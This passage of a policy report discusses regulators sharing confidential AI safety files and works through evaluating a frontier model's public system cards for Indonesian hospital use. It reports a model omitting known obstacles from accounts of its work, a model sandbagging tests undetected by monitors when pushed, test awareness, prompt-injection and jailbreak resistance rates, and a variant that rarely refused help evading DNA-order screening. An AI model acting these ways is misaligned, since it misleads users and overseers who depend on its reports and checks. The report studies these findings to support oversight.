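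- **No onward disclosure.** The regulator would need permission from the company or the agency that supplied the documents before it gave them to anyone else, including its own country's intelligence services and AI companies.
- **Storage and leaks.** The agreement would limit who could read the documents and require the regulator to report a leak immediately.

The ban on onward disclosure may be the hardest condition to trust. An intelligence service could use details of how to get past a model's safeguards to attack other countries, and the agency that supplied the details might never find out. The AI Office could reduce this risk by leaving them out of what it shares.

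Trust developed slowly even between wealthy regulators. The EU and the FDA signed their first confidentiality arrangement in 2003, but the FDA didn't commit to sharing full inspection reports, including trade secrets, until 2017. Both also had something to offer, because each inspected factories and reviewed drugs. A country that can't test AI models has much less to exchange, although it could offer reports of incidents or tests in its own languages.

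The World Health Organization (WHO) has a scheme that suits such countries better. If a manufacturer agrees, the WHO gives its full assessment of a medicine to regulators that promise to keep it confidential. Those regulators aim to decide within 90 days whether to approve the medicine. Kenya's regulator takes part, so it doesn't have to repeat the assessment, but it still makes its own decision.

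Drug companies have a reason to agree, because they can't sell the medicine in Kenya without approval. AI companies usually need no approval, so they have little to gain from letting the AI Office share their reports. A country could give them a reason by requiring a safety review before hospitals or banks may use a model, and offering a faster review to companies that agreed to share. This would also avoid some disputes about trade secrets, since the company would have agreed to the disclosure.

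### Whether companies would become less candid

Companies might tell regulators less if they knew other governments would read what they disclosed. Thurnherr warns that a company may withhold information from an institute that it thinks shares too much, especially if the institute can't compel answers or doesn't know what to ask for. The company might also become less willing to help develop standards. Each additional recipient also makes a leak more likely.

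A serious objection to sharing what companies provide voluntarily is that they could stop providing it. The British institute depends largely on companies' cooperation for its access to models, and the new American scheme is also voluntary. If either passed results to ten other governments against a company's wishes, the company could stop giving it early access, which would leave everyone, including those ten governments, with less information.

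The objection is weaker for the Model Report. Thurnherr wrote in early 2025, before the Code existed, and acknowledged that keeping companies cooperative might matter less once institutes had more power to demand information. The AI Office now has that power, and a signatory that omitted its test results to keep them from Kenya would break its commitments under the Code.

Still, a company can comply with the law and be unhelpful. California's summaries could lose the most detail because they have no required contents. A company that now writes ten frank pages could send one vague page instead and probably still comply. In the EU, staff could stop volunteering their doubts in meetings, which the Code's list of required contents doesn't cover.

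Regulators can limit the harm from sharing confidential information by passing on only part of what a developer has filed. The AI Office could tell Kenya whether a developer had tested its safeguards in Swahili, and roughly how they performed, without sending the Model Report. If the answer was confidential, the AI Office would still need a confidentiality arrangement, but the developer would have much less reason to object to sharing two sentences than everything it had filed.

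## A worked example of one model's public file

Few governments can see the confidential files, so most have to decide from public documents. This example uses GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, 2026. Suppose hospitals in Indonesia want their staff to use it to answer clinical questions and summarise patient records, and the health ministry has to approve or refuse. The country's security agency also wants to know whether the model would help someone attack hospital computers or make a biological weapon. Neither the ministry nor the agency can test the model.

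### The documents

The main document is OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which came out on the day of the release and also covers a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The card's findings below come from quotes and summaries in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) and Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). For medical use and the details of the cyber tests, this example instead uses OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026). That card describes the model's predecessor, so the ministry should check those answers against the newer card.

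The ministry also has OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, the public summary of its EU framework, but there doesn't seem to be a separate public summary of the Model Report. OpenAI's help page for European customers, *EU AI Act*, points to the framework, the company's system cards and its summaries of training content. Customers in the EU can use a form to request further documentation on a model. An Indonesian hospital could try the form, but it isn't meant for customers outside the EU.

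In the card, OpenAI rates models as "High" or "Critical" under its voluntary Preparedness Framework, whereas the Frontier Governance Framework uses three tiers. For cyberattacks, the definitions of Critical and Tier 3 are nearly identical in wording, and High for biology corresponds to Tier 2. An official who didn't notice the different scales might look for a definition of "Critical" in the Frontier Governance Framework and not find one.

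### Medical use

OpenAI tests its models on HealthBench, a set of realistic medical conversations, and grades the answers against criteria written by doctors. On September 22, 19 days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI corrected the card's HealthBench scores because it had run the test with the wrong settings. A ministry that had approved the model in the first week would have relied on the wrong figures, although OpenAI recorded the correction in the card's change log.

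Even a correct score is an average over many kinds of conversation, so a model could do well overall and still give poor advice about dengue fever, which Indonesian hospitals treat far more often than American ones.

The ministry should worry more about a finding on GPT-6.2 itself. OpenAI reports that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. If a nurse asked for a summary of a patient's record and the file with the blood tests wouldn't open, the model might write a fluent summary without mentioning that it never saw the results. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding tool, substantially reduce these omissions. But nurses don't use Codex, and the product they use may not have the same instructions.

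Hospitals also receive documents from strangers, and some could contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of such attacks. At that rate, about two out of every thousand would succeed. Real attackers might succeed more often, because OpenAI ran the test with GPT-Red, the same automated attack system it uses to train its models to resist attacks. The result is also weak evidence about a product that a local company builds on the model, since that company decides which documents the model reads and what it can do with them.

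### Cyberattacks

OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model reaches this level if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

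OpenAI's framework allows the company, as a precaution, to treat a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out. OpenAI took this position on GPT-6 Astra before release, but by September it had direct evidence. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that in expert-led tests, the model found previously unknown flaws in a browser and in the core of an operating system, and built working attacks on them.

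GPT-6 Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known flaws into attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it made a second test from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August 2026. All 20 were in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model beat GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin and found two more flaws that nobody had reported. Twenty flaws in one program are too few to estimate how often the model would succeed against other software. But Chrome is much better defended than the old software in many hospitals, so that software would probably be easier for the model to attack.

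This answers the security agency's question about what the model can do. What an ordinary customer could get it to do is less clear, because OpenAI ran these tests with a special level of access called Daybreak Blue instead of the default settings. The company relies on training its models to refuse and on classifiers, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. It found that GPT-6 Astra resisted attempts to get past its refusals better than GPT-5.6 Sol. But resistance fell in some tests with GPT-6.2, and OpenAI adjusted what the models would refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this solved only part of the problem.

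The agency can't do much about this through the ministry's decision, because criminals can still use GPT-6.2 Astra elsewhere even if the ministry keeps it out of hospitals. The agency should therefore get hospitals to fix their software whether or not their staff use the model.

### What a virology score of 61% shows

The best public evidence on biological weapons comes from an outside tester, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions about research and laboratory work with viruses, compared with a human expert baseline of 21.6%. SecureBio chose its own methods, although OpenAI suggested ways to get the model's best performance.

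The test has enough questions to show that the model beats the experts on it. The original version has 322, which gives a margin of error of about five percentage points (1.96 × √(0.61 × 0.39 ÷ 322) ≈ 0.053). SecureBio ran the test at least ten times, but repeating the same questions doesn't make them more representative of virology.

It is much less clear that GPT-6.2 Astra knows more biology than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher on virology, but lower on tests of molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio describes the changes as mixed. An official who saw only the virology scores might wrongly conclude that the danger had grown.

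The model's true ability could be higher than 61%. SecureBio had 18 days between getting access and delivering its final report, and a determined group could spend months finding better ways to use the model. OpenAI says in its framework that it treats a single round of such testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested than its predecessor did. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could deliberately do badly on a test without its monitors noticing, at least when testers pushed it to evade them. Nothing suggests that GPT-6.2 Astra did this in SecureBio's tests, but the possibility makes a low score on a dangerous ability less reassuring than it used to be.

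The score also doesn't show what a customer would get. SecureBio tested a variant with the biology classifiers switched off and left out the questions that the model refused. If a model refused 20 questions out of 100 and answered 49 of the other 80 correctly, its score would be 61% (49 ÷ 80), but someone asking all 100 would get only 49 right answers. With the classifiers on, that person might get far fewer.

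It also doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon, since answering a question about a virus is different from growing one. OpenAI's High rating addresses that more directly, because it concerns how much a model would help a novice. The card includes some practical tests, but they are exploratory. In one that Turner quotes, the research group Sequitur had the model modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory. In another, OpenAI asked it to predict the outcomes of unpublished experiments, using 21 results from seven academics. If a model predicted 14 of the 21 correctly, its real success rate could plausibly be between about 43% and 85%.

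SecureBio's most important finding was that, with the classifiers off, an early variant of the model refused only 2.1% of requests for help evading the checks that DNA manufacturers run on orders. Previous models had refused all of them. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused 100%. The variants with the full safeguards that customers get had refused every request throughout.

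This is good evidence that the full safeguards worked on this task, and that outside testing improved the model. But OpenAI knew which test the early variant had failed, so a perfect score on the same test doesn't show that the model would refuse a different dangerous request. The model's own refusals matter because, as SecureBio points out, users may find a way around the classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for customers it trusts.

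### Languages, products and versions

OpenAI's cards are of little help with Indonesian. A footnote in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) links to a list of the languages ChatGPT supports. The link leads to a help page on changing ChatGPT's language setting, so it may only show that the menus are available in Indonesian. The card's table of contents has no section on results by language. The health section of the GPT-6 Astra card covers HealthBench and a test of conversations about mental health, but lists no separate results for other languages.

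OpenAI may already have useful data on Indonesian conversations. To predict how GPT-5.6 Sol would behave, it took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed it, had the new model write a new final answer to each, and counted how many of these answers broke OpenAI's rules. It chose the conversations at random, so some were presumably in Indonesian. If OpenAI did the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, it could report the Indonesian results separately without designing a new test.

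The ministry also needs to find out what the hospitals would be buying. GPT-6.2 Astra is available through ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API (Rojas, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, 2026). OpenAI also has a product for hospitals, and on November 16 it announced agents for it that can operate other healthcare software (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). OpenAI released GPT-6.2 the next day, so the hospital product may have been running on an older model. Some features aren't available everywhere. For example, the option to connect medical records to ChatGPT launched in July for users in the United States (OpenAI, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*, 2026).

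Businesses using GPT-5.6 through the API could write their own rules for when the model needed a person's approval before acting. If GPT-6.2 Astra works the same way, a company in Jakarta could let it send messages to patients without a nurse's approval. OpenAI's test results wouldn't necessarily apply to that product, even though the model is the same.

Versions change quickly too. Between September 3 and November 17, OpenAI published at least four cards or addenda on closely related models. Two were the Astra cards. *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an October update, and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers GPT-6.1 Terra. A ministry that took three months to decide could approve a model that OpenAI had already replaced.

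A model can also change just before its release. Some early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops or stopped before finishing a task. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI thought these reviewers might have missed last-minute improvements. SecureBio received its updated variants on November 6 and delivered its final report on November 13. It isn't clear whether OpenAI changed anything relevant to SecureBio's tests after that.

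### The answers

| Question | Evidence | Who ran the test | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the model give good medical advice? | HealthBench scores for GPT-6 Astra, corrected after 19 days | OpenAI | Partly supported |
| Does it do so in Indonesian? | A list of languages that ChatGPT supports | Nobody, as far as these documents show | Missing |
| Does it tell staff when it couldn't finish a task? | More likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles | OpenAI | Partly supported: no rate for hospital work |
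| Can hidden instructions hijack it? | GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks | OpenAI | Partly supported |
| Would the hospitals get the tested version? | Several products, frequent updates and late changes | Not a matter for testing | Missing |
| Can it find and exploit unknown software flaws? | Critical rating; GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser and an operating system | OpenAI, with tests led by experts | Supported |
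| Could an ordinary customer get that help? | Lower resistance in some tests, then an adjustment | OpenAI | Partly supported |
| How much damage could an attack do in Indonesia? | Nothing on local hospitals | Nobody, as far as these documents show | Missing |
| Does it know more virology than experts do? | About 61%, against 21.6% for experts | SecureBio | Supported for this test |
| Would it help a novice make a biological weapon? | High rating; exploratory laboratory tests | OpenAI and Sequitur | Partly supported |
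| Do the safeguards block that help? | Full safeguards refused 100% of requests on one task | SecureBio | Partly supported |

The public file contains stronger evidence that the model is dangerous if misused than that it is good enough to use in a hospital. This is partly because the laws are about catastrophic risk, and most medical mistakes aren't catastrophic in that sense.

On this evidence, the ministry shouldn't let staff rely on the model for clinical advice in Indonesian. It could reasonably allow a small trial in which staff use the model to draft letters and summaries and check each one against the patient's record. The trial would also produce the Indonesian results that the file lacks. The ministry would learn more about how the model performs in its own hospitals from a few hundred summaries checked by doctors than it could from HealthBench.

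### What only the EU file would add

If OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra on the EU market on November 17 and used the Code's extension, the AI Office might not receive the full Model Report until December 8. Once it is complete, the report should contain several things that would help Indonesia:

- Random samples from each relevant test, which might show whether OpenAI tested the model in Indonesian.
- A comparison of the cyber risks with the safeguards on and with the model's full abilities drawn out. The published results for GPT-6 Astra are mostly about what it can do with special access.
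- The reasons why OpenAI accepts the risks of releasing a model it rates as Critical, and the conditions that would make it reconsider. OpenAI's framework confirms that the company writes these down, but it doesn't promise to publish them.
- The differences between the versions on the EU market and their safeguards, which might show whether OpenAI changed the model after SecureBio's tests.
- OpenAI's plans for the next six months.

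The report probably wouldn't contain HealthBench scores in Indonesian, because the Code is about systemic risks. To get those scores, the ministry has to ask OpenAI or run its own trial.

### Questions for OpenAI

The ministry should ask about the particular product that the hospitals want to use:

1. Which model and version does this product run on, and how much notice will you give us before you change it?
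2. How did that version score on HealthBench in Indonesian, and how many conversations did you test?
3. When the model can't open a file or finish a task in this product, how often does it fail to tell the user?
4. How often does it refuse dangerous requests about biology and cyberattacks in Indonesian, compared with the same requests in English?
5. Which safeguards are on by default, and which customers in Indonesia can have them switched off?
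6. Can a local reseller change when the model has to ask a person before it acts?
7. What did you change in GPT-6.2 Astra after November 13, and which safety tests did you repeat?
8. If the model is involved in an attack on an Indonesian hospital, whom will you tell, and how soon?

California's ban on misleading statements probably wouldn't cover OpenAI's answers about medical advice or unfinished summaries, so the ministry should write those answers into the contract.
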